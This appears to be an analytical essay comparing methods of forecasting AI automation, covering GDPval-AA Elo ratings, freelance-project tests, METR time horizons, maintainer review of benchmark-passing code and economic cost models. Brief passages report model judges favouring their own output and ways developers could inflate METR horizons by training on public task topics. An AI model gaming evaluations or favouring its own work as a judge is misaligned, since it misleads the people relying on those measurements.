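Many recent reports of GDPval results refer to GDPval-AA, a separate test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It uses the same 220 tasks but no human graders or human deliverables. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each comparison pairs two models' submissions, in random order and without the models' names, and one of three other models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) judges them. The first version used only Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

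Artificial Analysis converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes one DeepSeek model's score at 1600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, which implies that the judges would prefer its work to the DeepSeek model's about 82% of the time. Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) trail it by less than the margin of error, which is about 26 points either way.

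These ratings can't show when a model reaches the level of a human professional, because the scale doesn't include any professionals. The ratings would be the same whether all the models were worse than professionals or all were better. Ratings from different versions aren't comparable either, since the anchor has changed.

Model judges also may not share human experts' standards. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 and found that it agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, nearly as often as human graders agreed with each other (70.8%). But agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's strongest models, and they cite evidence that models favour their own output. A panel of judges from three companies reduces the advantage of any one company's models, but it would not correct any preference that all three judges share and human experts lack, such as one for longer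 reports.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on projects that freelancers had done for pay. Human evaluators compared each AI result with the freelancer's deliverable. They judged the best system's work acceptable to a reasonable client and at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of projects (its automation rate). By contrast, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons in the GDPval paper, which came out the same month.

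Much of the gap comes from the kinds of work tested. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, whereas the freelance projects include 3D models, animation, architectural drawings and games. Models in 2025 were much better at writing than at producing files that had to look right. Even in GDPval, GPT-5 made egregious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files with the original instructions and 64% with improved ones.

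The freelance projects also tend to be longer. GDPval's win rates were highest for tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. A client who commissions a complete project needs every part of it to work, so the chance of failure grows with the number of parts. If a project has 20 parts and a system does each acceptably 85% of the time, independently of the others, it delivers a complete project about 4% of the time. A system could therefore do well on tasks the size of one part and still have an automation rate below 10%.

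The two results can both be right, and they show that one percentage reveals little about automation in general. A forecaster who extrapolated from GDPval in October 2025 would have thought parity was months away, while one who used the freelance projects would have started from only 2.5%. That figure is too old to describe current systems, given how far the GDPval rates have risen since.

### Fiction in the style of famous authors

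Literary writing is a useful comparison because a reader can judge a short passage from the page alone. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes competed with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Nobel laureates. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. Twenty-eight of the readers had MFA training, and the others were college-educated general readers.

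The researchers tried to get a model to imitate an author, either by giving it instructions and examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning it (training it further) on that author's books. Both general readers and MFA-trained readers preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to those of the human writers, the general readers by a wider margin.

Fine-tuning also removed the usual signs of AI writing. Detection programs flagged 97% of passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Here, training models to imitate particular people more closely made their work harder for programs to detect and more popular with expert readers, much as Barnett and Besiroglu would expect. In GDPval, by contrast, models overtook the experts while keeping recognisable habits.

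The human competitors were at a disadvantage because they were imitating other authors instead of writing in their own voices. A 450-word passage also needs no plot and little consistency between events, the areas where a model's faults might appear in a novel. The experiment is strong evidence about style in short passages, which is a small part of what novelists do.

### Research papers

Barnett and Besiroglu chose the scientific paper as their threshold, and journals and conferences already have experts judge papers without knowing who wrote them. Peer reviewers decide whether a paper deserves publication based on its substance, at least in principle, so an accepted AI-written paper would have met the standard that researchers apply to one another.

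A few AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and reviewers scored one of them highly enough for acceptance. But workshops are less selective than the main conference, and one success is weak evidence when reviews are noisy. If a mediocre paper has a 20% chance of being accepted, a system that submits three has a 49% chance of at least one acceptance, and a system that submits ten has an 89% chance. It would be more informative to compare the acceptance rate over all of a system's submissions with the rate for human papers at the same venue.

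*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) criticises this kind of test, arguing that peer review is overstretched, random and often poor. The researchers, from Princeton and several other institutions, took two high-quality unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and gave AI agents the central research question of each. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote the original papers, who knew the problems far better than peer reviewers would, then graded the results.

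The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Readers of Barnett's post had worried about this gap between writing and discovery. An agent that can run experiments and describe them can produce a document with every section of a paper without finding anything out. A hurried reviewer might miss that, but someone who has spent months on the question is much less likely to.

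Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew their own solutions when grading and may have been unsympathetic to a different approach, a weakness that blind review avoids. The standard was also higher than the Direct Approach's, because the agents had to match good research, not just an average paper. Still, I would give this test more weight than an accepted workshop paper as evidence about whether agents can replace researchers.

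The evidence from mathematics is more favourable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240, and it has published the proof. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, so the judge sees everything the result depends on and doesn't need to consider who wrote it. Most sciences have no equivalent, because checking an experiment means repeating it.

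### What a forecast from win rates would need

Win rates give forecasters a number that rises before a machine can do the whole job, which Nilsson's employment test did not. But they are hard to extrapolate. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly. The win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 39.0% for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 1.8 points a month. At that pace it would have reached 84.9% in October 2027, but GPT-5.5 reached that rate by mid-2026.

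A straight line is a poor choice because a percentage can't exceed 100. The logarithm of the odds, which Elo ratings measure, has no such limit, but extrapolating it gives June 2027, still about a year too late. Ties may explain part of the error, since the paper's definition excludes them from the early rates and OpenAI includes them in the later ones. If a fifth of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, it won 65% outright, a rate the straight line would have reached in November 2026. But Claude's rise from 47.6% to 80.3%, which includes ties at both ends, took less than a year.

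OpenAI has also published the 220 tasks, so developers can now train and adjust their models on similar work. Some of the rise may reflect preparation for this kind of task rather than general improvement. A set of private tasks, graded by humans at regular intervals, would make the trend much easier to interpret.

The forecaster also has to decide which win rate counts as automation. At about 28%, a model saves a reviewing expert some time. At parity, it does the average task as well as the expert. Neither rate shows that an employer can do without the expert. That depends mostly on how bad the model's worst work is and whether anybody catches it. The share of deliverables unfit for use would be a better basis for a threshold, provided graders rated human work on the same scale.

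Even a well-chosen threshold applies only to the work in the sample. GDPval gives every occupation five graded tasks, so private detectives, who earn $2.4 billion a year in total, count as much as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. Estimating how much paid work models can do would require weighting the occupations by total wages and accounting for the parts of each job that GDPval leaves out. GDPval includes registered nurses because GPT-4o classified most of their tasks as digital or knowledge work, but the benchmark tests only what a nurse could do at a computer.

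The tasks also come with unusually clear instructions. Graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified, with the context included in the request. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The benchmark excludes tasks that involve talking to colleagues or that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. Much of many professionals' value comes from finding out what the client actually needs, which win rates on prepared requests don't measure.

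Finally, the judges have to check whether the work is correct, which takes more than reading it. In an hour with the reference files, a judge can find a missing section but may miss a wrong formula in a large spreadsheet. Artificial Analysis is stricter about correctness in another of its tests, a version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey. A submission scores zero if it contains even one serious claim that the source documents contradict or don't support. Harvey's studies had found that such errors were a main reason human experts preferred one answer to another. The judges in that test are models, but human graders could apply the same rule if they had time to trace each claim.

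Judges who face the consequences of their choices, as software maintainers do when they accept a change, would be better still. An accountant who files a model's tax return will eventually learn whether the tax office accepts it. GDPval's graders never used the work they chose, so they could not discover mistakes that appear only in use.

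## Comparison with forecasts from benchmark trends

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so most forecasters extrapolate scores on benchmarks that a computer can mark. Percentage scores eventually reach a maximum, as GDPval's win rates will. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, avoids this by converting scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

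### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, which works as follows:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. There are 228, and they take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
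2. Professionals with about five years' experience do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate if it has no reliable time.
3. A model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

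The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of just under 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The curve gives it an 80% chance on a task of about 70 minutes and a 40% chance on one of 24 hours.

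METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave these values in January.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

In March, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5 fell to 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released in February, was at 719 minutes.

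The time horizon of the best models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR's usual milestone is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's horizon. At these three rates, models would reach it in early 2028, mid-2027 and January 2027 respectively. METR originally extrapolated that they would reach it in 2030.

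METR's tasks are now too short to show whether the trend is continuing. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task is longer than 30 hours. In January, only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

Near this ceiling, the result depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests the effect of counting Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This makes the curve steeper, which lowers the model's horizon from 12 hours to nine. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the horizon to about seven hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis decisions.

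### Two lengths that grow at different speeds

K-performance is also a length, but it measures how much text a judge needs to identify the model, whereas the time horizon measures how much work the model can complete. A harmless habit, such as overusing "crucial", lowers k-performance without affecting the time horizon. A wrong answer in prose indistinguishable from a human's may lower the time horizon without affecting k-performance. There is no fixed conversion between the two measures, because a day's debugging may produce only three lines of code.

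K-performance and METR's time horizon both depend on which people are used to measure them. K-performance is longer when the judges are inattentive, and the time horizon is longer when the people METR times are slow. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), a critique of the ways people measure AI progress, gives an example in which METR's engineers did maintenance tasks on METR's own code about ten times as fast as the contractors who supplied the timings.

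The two lengths grow at very different rates. Under the published scaling law, k grows in proportion to effective compute to the power 0.154. The next table uses the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Crox found, and a faster 15-fold rate for comparison.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k, published law, compute growing 10.7-fold | 1.4-fold | 23 months |
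| k, corrected law, compute growing 10.7-fold | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
| k, published law, compute growing 15-fold | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
| Time horizon since 2019 | 3.6-fold | 6.4 months |
| Time horizon since 2023 | 6.9-fold | 4.3 months |
| Time horizon since 2024 | 17-fold | 2.9 months |

Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 the horizon grew about 200-fold, while k should have roughly tripled. For k to double every 196 days, effective compute would have to grow more than 4,000-fold a year.

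The two methods still give fairly similar dates, because k needs fewer doublings. By the earlier estimate, experienced readers needed 230 to 450 tokens to recognise a model at GPT-4's level, so k must double about four times to reach the 5,600 tokens of an average paper. At 23 months per doubling, that happens between 2030 and 2032. The horizon must double 11.5 times to get from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to a working month. That happens in 2029 at the slowest of the three rates and in 2027 at the middle one.

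### Why horizons grow faster

Post-training probably accounts for much of the difference. The calculation of k uses only the loss from text prediction, whereas horizons are measured on finished models that developers have also trained with rewards for solving problems. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that developers can train on any task a program can grade, and METR's tasks are all of this kind. This makes it hard to design such tasks without overestimating how well models do in practice.

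*METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. Developers can expand it much faster than their total budget while its share is small, but not for long.

Counting post-training as extra effective compute still doesn't close the gap. MIRI's highest estimate was that the compute needed to match a given test result fell 60-fold each year. If actual compute also grew 3.6-fold a year, k would double every ten months under the published law.

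The remaining difference can arise because the two methods count different errors. If a model fails at a constant rate per minute of human work, its horizon is inversely proportional to that failure rate, just as k is inversely proportional to the divergence per token. On the 2019 trend, the failure rate halves every 196 days, while the divergence takes nearly two years to halve. Both can be true if most of the divergence consists of differences that don't make a task fail. For example, a model can still differ from a person in its choice of adjectives long after it has stopped making reasoning mistakes.

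Lewis thinks the exponential growth of time horizons may have more to do with people than with AI. The time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so a model that can handle steadily harder tasks will complete exponentially longer ones. On METR's tasks, each gain of about six percentage points in the overall score doubles the horizon. If the horizon were directly proportional to capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which seems absurd. This is a good reason to compare the methods by the dates they forecast and not by their growth rates.

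The choice of tasks affects the length of the time horizon more clearly than its growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A 100-fold gap is between six and seven doublings, or about three and a half years at the 2019 rate. METR also tends to choose tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two, which could favour the abilities that developers are about to improve.

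Still, the growth rate depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Lewis suspects that the speed-up in 2024 is partly an artefact, because it happened as models moved from very short tasks to longer ones, where a small improvement may raise the score more. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the 2025 results depended on 14 tasks of one to four hours, whose topics were public. A developer could therefore raise a model's horizon by training on those topics, even without meaning to.

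### What reliability costs

A 50% chance of success is too low for most work. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. To estimate the horizon at higher success rates, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. If T is its 50% horizon, then

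chance of success = (1/2)^(t/T)

An agent has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, T, because it has to complete two stretches that each have a 50% chance of success. The horizon for any other success rate p is T × ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about one seventieth.

Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, models would reach a given task length at 80% reliability about a year after reaching it at 50%, and at 99% about four years after. If models reached a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in mid-2027, they would reach it at 99% in 2031, or in 2029 if horizons doubled every 131 days.

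Ord's model fitted the original data about as well as METR's, with one parameter for each agent instead of two. Under Ord's model, an agent's 80% horizon is always about a third of its 50% horizon, which explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the ratio was about a quarter, which is close to a third given the noise. The natural interpretation is that a long task consists of many steps, failing any step fails the task, and agents seldom recover from mistakes.

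Later evidence went against a constant rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve in which the failure rate can change during a task:

chance of success = (1/2)^((t/T)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives Ord's model, and a κ below 1 means that failures become less frequent as the task goes on. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every AI model tested, with recent models between 0.6 and 0.9. For people it was about 0.37, so someone who gets through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

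In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded from this that his assumption of a constant hazard rate was probably wrong. If the rate falls during a task, an agent does better than he had predicted on very long tasks but worse on short ones, so tasks must be even shorter for the agent to complete them with high reliability. The table shows the consequences for a model with a 12-hour horizon.

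| Success required | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) | METR's curve for Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 50 minutes | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |

The last row is little more than a guess. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Hamilton's curve fits the existing data about as well as METR's does, and Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". His figure of one seventieth is best read as an optimistic estimate.

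GPT-5's results also suggest that tasks of the same length can differ in their chance of failure. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can by itself produce Hamilton's result, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote. If the failure rate is constant within each task but higher for some tasks than for others, the hard tasks account for most of the early failures, and the attempts that last longer are mostly at easier tasks. This variation between tasks matters to an employer, who could safely delegate the third of tasks on which GPT-5 always succeeds if someone could identify them in advance.

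### When maintainers review the code

Time horizons depend on automatic marking, which checks only what the tests cover. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared such tests with expert judgement. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and the project's tests check whether it works. METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 changes by five AI models, about nine in ten of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and decided whether they would accept it.

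The reviewers also looked at 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them this time. That makes 68% a well-founded threshold, since a model whose changes were indistinguishable from the human ones would have the same acceptance rate. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the share of changes that passed the tests. The reviewers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed.

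Some changes were rejected only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which would make the code harder to maintain. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the problem at all, even though they had passed the automatic marking. The judges in this study found defects that the marking missed, including some that a user would notice.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR is more confident that the gap is large than it is in the exact figures, because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length. If the gap stayed at about sixfold, it would delay a forecast by roughly a year at the 131-day doubling time. The delay would be longer if acceptance also improved more slowly than test scores. METR found some sign of this, but it largely disappeared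 when the comparison included only models that had been the best at their release.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after comments from the maintainers. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim to have found a limit to what the models can do. The newest model tested dates from September 2025. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, so none of them had to maintain the code afterwards.

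Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but correct solution. METR's maintainers reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid changes for only one of those problems. In this sample, lenient tests were a much bigger issue than strict ones.

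### Whether loss predicts benchmark scores

If a model's training loss reliably predicted its benchmark scores, a forecaster could combine the two methods by projecting the loss from the scaling law, then the horizon from the loss. Lewis doubts that loss measures capability and compares it with reaction time in people. Reaction time is easy to measure precisely and is weakly correlated with intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent. Likewise, a model with ten times as much effective compute isn't necessarily ten times as capable.

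A simple calculation shows how the two can diverge. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model must get all of them right.

| Errors per step | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |

These improvements almost quintuple the model's score, but they hardly change its average loss if the important decisions take up only a few of the thousands of tokens in its output. In principle, a forecaster could still predict the score from the loss, but only by knowing how errors at the important steps fall as the average loss falls. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate this from the scores of earlier models, so the method then depends on benchmarks as much as METR's does.

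Post-training further complicates the estimate because it can raise a model's score a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. If effective compute and the horizon had a fixed relationship, and 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute produced the 196-day doubling time, then the 89-day doubling time since 2024 would have required about 185-fold yearly growth. MIRI's higher estimates of algorithmic progress allow for roughly that much growth, but they include gains from post-training. Lewis suspects instead that the change in 2024 came partly from the tasks.

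Loss is therefore most useful for comparing models before post-training, especially if their developers trained them in similar ways.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Direct Approach | Time horizon | Blind expert review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it measures | Distance from human text | Length of tasks completed | Whether experts accept or prefer the work |
| Where the threshold comes from | Length of text and slowdown factor, both guesses | A length and a success rate that the forecaster picks | Experts' verdicts on human work |
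| How to check it | Detection experiments with pure text predictors | Test each new model | Repeat with other experts, or put the work to use |
| How it saturates | The loss gets too close to an uncertain floor | Models outgrow the longest tasks | Nearly all the work passes, or judges can't assess it |

Time horizons are very useful for forecasting when automation will happen because a forecaster learns within months whether the trend is holding, at least while METR has enough long tasks. The Direct Approach needs no new tasks as models improve, but nobody can check its central quantity on the post-trained models that people use. Expert review has the best threshold of the three methods, but it is also the slowest and most expensive, so it makes more sense to use it on a sample of work to correct the time horizons than to use it in place of them.

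The threshold is the weakest part of a forecast from time horizons. One working month is a round number, and METR has no evidence that a model which reaches it could take over a job, since METR's tasks involve no colleagues and supply all the necessary context. Other forecasters use much longer thresholds. According to Lewis, the AI Futures timelines model extrapolates the 80% horizon to between three and 125 years. That model also allows each doubling to come faster than the last, and METR notes that changing this assumption alone can move the forecast for an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

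## Comparison with economic approaches

An employer who considers using AI for a task wants to know whether it would cost less than a worker and still deliver the required quality. Suppose the worker charges h for the task, one attempt by the AI costs a, and checking the result costs c. The AI's work is good enough with probability p, and when it isn't, the worker does the whole task. Trying the AI first then costs, on average,

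a + c + (1 − p)h

This is cheaper than going straight to the worker when

p > (a + c)/h

If h is $100 and a is $2, the AI has to succeed more than 22% of the time when checking costs $20, and more than 62% of the time when checking costs $60. The price of the model hardly matters here, since a free model would still have to succeed more than 20% or 60% of the time. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to working time in its cost analysis of GDPval.

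The rule leaves out errors that the checker misses. If the AI makes one more such error per 100 tasks than a human worker would, and each costs $5,000, the extra errors add $50 to the average cost of a task and raise the first threshold from 22% to 72%. Legal liability also raises the threshold when the firm has to compensate a customer. The rule also leaves out the cost of integration. If connecting the model to the firm's records and retraining staff costs $100,000, a firm with 10,000 such tasks pays another $10 per task, which raises the threshold from 22% to 32%. A firm with 1,000 tasks pays another $100 per task and should keep the worker even if the AI never fails.

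An employer can also stop checking the AI's work. If bad work that reaches a customer costs L, checking is worthwhile as long as (1 − p)(L − h) is greater than c. With a $20 check, the firm should keep checking until the AI's failure rate falls to about 2.2% if L is $1,000, or about 0.2% if L is $10,000. So the AI in this example starts to save money at a success rate of 22%, but the expert who checks it remains worth paying until that rate reaches about 98% or more.

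An AI can meet these conditions even if clients can easily tell its reports from an expert's. If 70% of its reports were good enough, using it would reduce the average cost from $100 to $52, including the $20 check. A model that is indistinguishable from an expert can also fail to meet the conditions, because it may cost more than the expert. Barnett and Besiroglu's method estimates the compute for training and leaves out the costs of running the model, checking its work and fitting it into a business.

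### Ratings of exposure

Many economic forecasts begin with ratings of how much AI could affect each task in the economy. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had human annotators and GPT-4 apply the same rubric to descriptions of US jobs. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a worker needs without lowering the quality. Svanberg, Li and colleagues note in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) that about half of all tasks were rated as at least partly automatable.

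The raters judged descriptions of tasks, not a model's actual work. Exposure also doesn't show that a worker is replaceable, because a task that takes half as long still needs a worker. Ratings of this kind indicate where AI might matter, but they don't include an estimate of when.

Newer measures include some of the missing economics. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed if current technology can perform, transform or reorganise a nontrivial share of its core well and reliably enough, at an acceptable cost. One of its four exposure levels is for tasks where technology can take over part of the work but people remain central. A separate label marks tasks where the technology would only substitute for labour. The ratings also cover conventional software and robots, so a task can be rated highly for reasons unrelated to language models.

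The *Atlas* rates each task separately for each country. This makes sense under the cost rule, because the required success rate depends on wages. If the worker charges $10 instead of $100 and the check costs $2 instead of $20, but the model still costs $2, the required success rate rises from 22% to 40%.

Another study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), draws on thousands of evaluations by workers. Its title contrasts sudden jumps in what AI can do with gradual improvement across many tasks. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes the sudden jumps as a common misconception in its account of the study. Gradual improvement would make recent progress a better guide to the next few years, which would help any forecast based on extrapolation, including from training loss.

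### Equal ability at a higher price

Svanberg and colleagues wanted to know which exposed tasks firms would actually pay to automate. They chose computer vision, where the costs are better understood than for language models, and proceeded as follows:

1. They searched the US Department of Labor's occupational database for tasks that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for defects, and found 420.
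2. They asked people who knew these tasks how accurate a worker has to be.
3. They estimated the cost of building a system with that accuracy and running it for five years, including engineering, data, training and maintenance.
4. They counted a task as worth automating at a given firm if the system cost less than the labour it replaced.

Their example is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking food quality. A camera that did this equally well would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain.

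Svanberg and colleagues assumed systems exactly as capable as the workers. They argued that a firm wouldn't replace a good worker with a machine whose performance would get a worker dismissed, and that a system better than the worker would usually become affordable only later. They therefore assumed something close to the condition whose arrival Barnett and Besiroglu try to forecast, and found that only 23% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating.

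Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* compares this 23% with the 80% of vision tasks that are technically feasible to automate, and attributes the gap to the cost of adapting systems to each business. According to The Decoder, the tasks that vision systems could do account for 1.6% of US pay, so the part worth automating would be about 0.4% of US pay.

High accuracy is expensive because the number of training examples needed rises steeply as the permitted error rate falls. Svanberg and colleagues use a formula in which this number is proportional to 1/(error rate)^(1/0.12), so halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many examples. Spreading the cost over more work makes a system more attractive, and they call the amount of work at which it becomes as cheap as human labour the minimum viable scale.

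Scale matters even more for a near-perfect imitator of scientists. At 2023 prices, training one would cost about $50 trillion under the published scaling law, which requires 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for an average paper and a slowdown of 53. It would cost about $500 billion under the corrected law, which requires 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Running the model takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so writing one paper would cost only a dollar or two. If the model wrote 120 million papers, as many as are in Fire and Guestrin's collection, its training would still cost about $420,000 per paper under the published law and $4,200 under the corrected one. An employer would pay $4,200 much more readily than $420,000, even though both models pass the same judge.

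*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, drops the assumption of equal ability. In its model, each firm chooses how accurate a vision system to buy, and people do whatever the system leaves unfinished. The unfinished part is measured by entropy, which the Direct Approach also uses. For example, a worker who must sort an item into one of eight equally likely classes faces 3 bits of uncertainty. If the AI narrows the choice to two equally likely classes, 1 bit remains. If the worker's time is proportional to the uncertainty, the AI saves two thirds of that time.

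Barnett and Besiroglu count bits of evidence about who produced a text, while Li and colleagues count bits of uncertainty about the right answer. The latter is much closer to what an employer pays to remove.

Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people who knew the tasks and estimated that the vision tasks worth automating for a single firm account for about 11% of the pay for all vision tasks. Most of the saving came from partial automation, which they argue is often cheapest even in the long run, because the last improvements in accuracy cost far more than the labour they save. The 11% share rises sharply if one system serves the whole economy. MIT IDE reports that vision systems would be worth using for work that accounts for less than 4% of total US pay.

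Both papers probably understate what language models can profitably automate now. A firm that wants a vision system for its own products has to pay for much of the development, whereas the developer of a language model spreads training costs over millions of users. Each firm still has to pay for integration and checking, but Li and colleagues expect a considerably larger share once they extend the method to language models.

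### Training compute and workers' productivity

The closest economic counterpart to the Direct Approach is a pair of experiments by the Yale economist Ali Merali on how the compute used to train a model relates to the productivity of people using it. Merali (2024), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 language models or to no model. They completed 1,800 short tasks, and experienced translators graded the results. Merali (2025), a second paper with the same main title, ran a similar experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took about 26 minutes on average.

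The table shows how the outcomes changed with each tenfold increase in training compute, with k-performance for comparison.

| Outcome | Change with ten times the compute |
| --- | --- |
| Translators' time per task | 12.3% less |
| Translators' grades, on a seven-point scale | 0.25 points higher |
| Consultants', analysts' and managers' time per task | About 6% less, but statistically uncertain |
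| Grades for AI working alone on analytical tasks | 0.51 points higher |
| Grades for people using AI on analytical tasks | No clear change |
| k-performance under the published scaling law | 43% longer |

The 6% figure has a p-value of about 0.31, so an effect this large would appear by chance in nearly a third of such experiments if compute made no difference. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly improvement to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but this split relies on the same imprecise estimate. The evidence is stronger for the combined effect of compute and algorithms, which is an 8% reduction in working time per year of model progress.

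At that rate, task time halves in about eight years, while k-performance doubles in about two years and METR's time horizons have been doubling in months. A likely reason is that workers still have to read the request, give the model instructions and check its answers. The workers had only a basic chatbot with limited access to tools, so the experiment is weak evidence about current agents. On tasks that took several steps in other software, the benefit of having AI at all was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

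On analytical tasks, people without AI received an average grade of 3.52 out of 7. The best models working alone scored more than 6, but people using AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. They improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. For such short tasks, an employer might get better work at lower cost by leaving the worker out. A study of assisted workers alone would not reveal this possibility.

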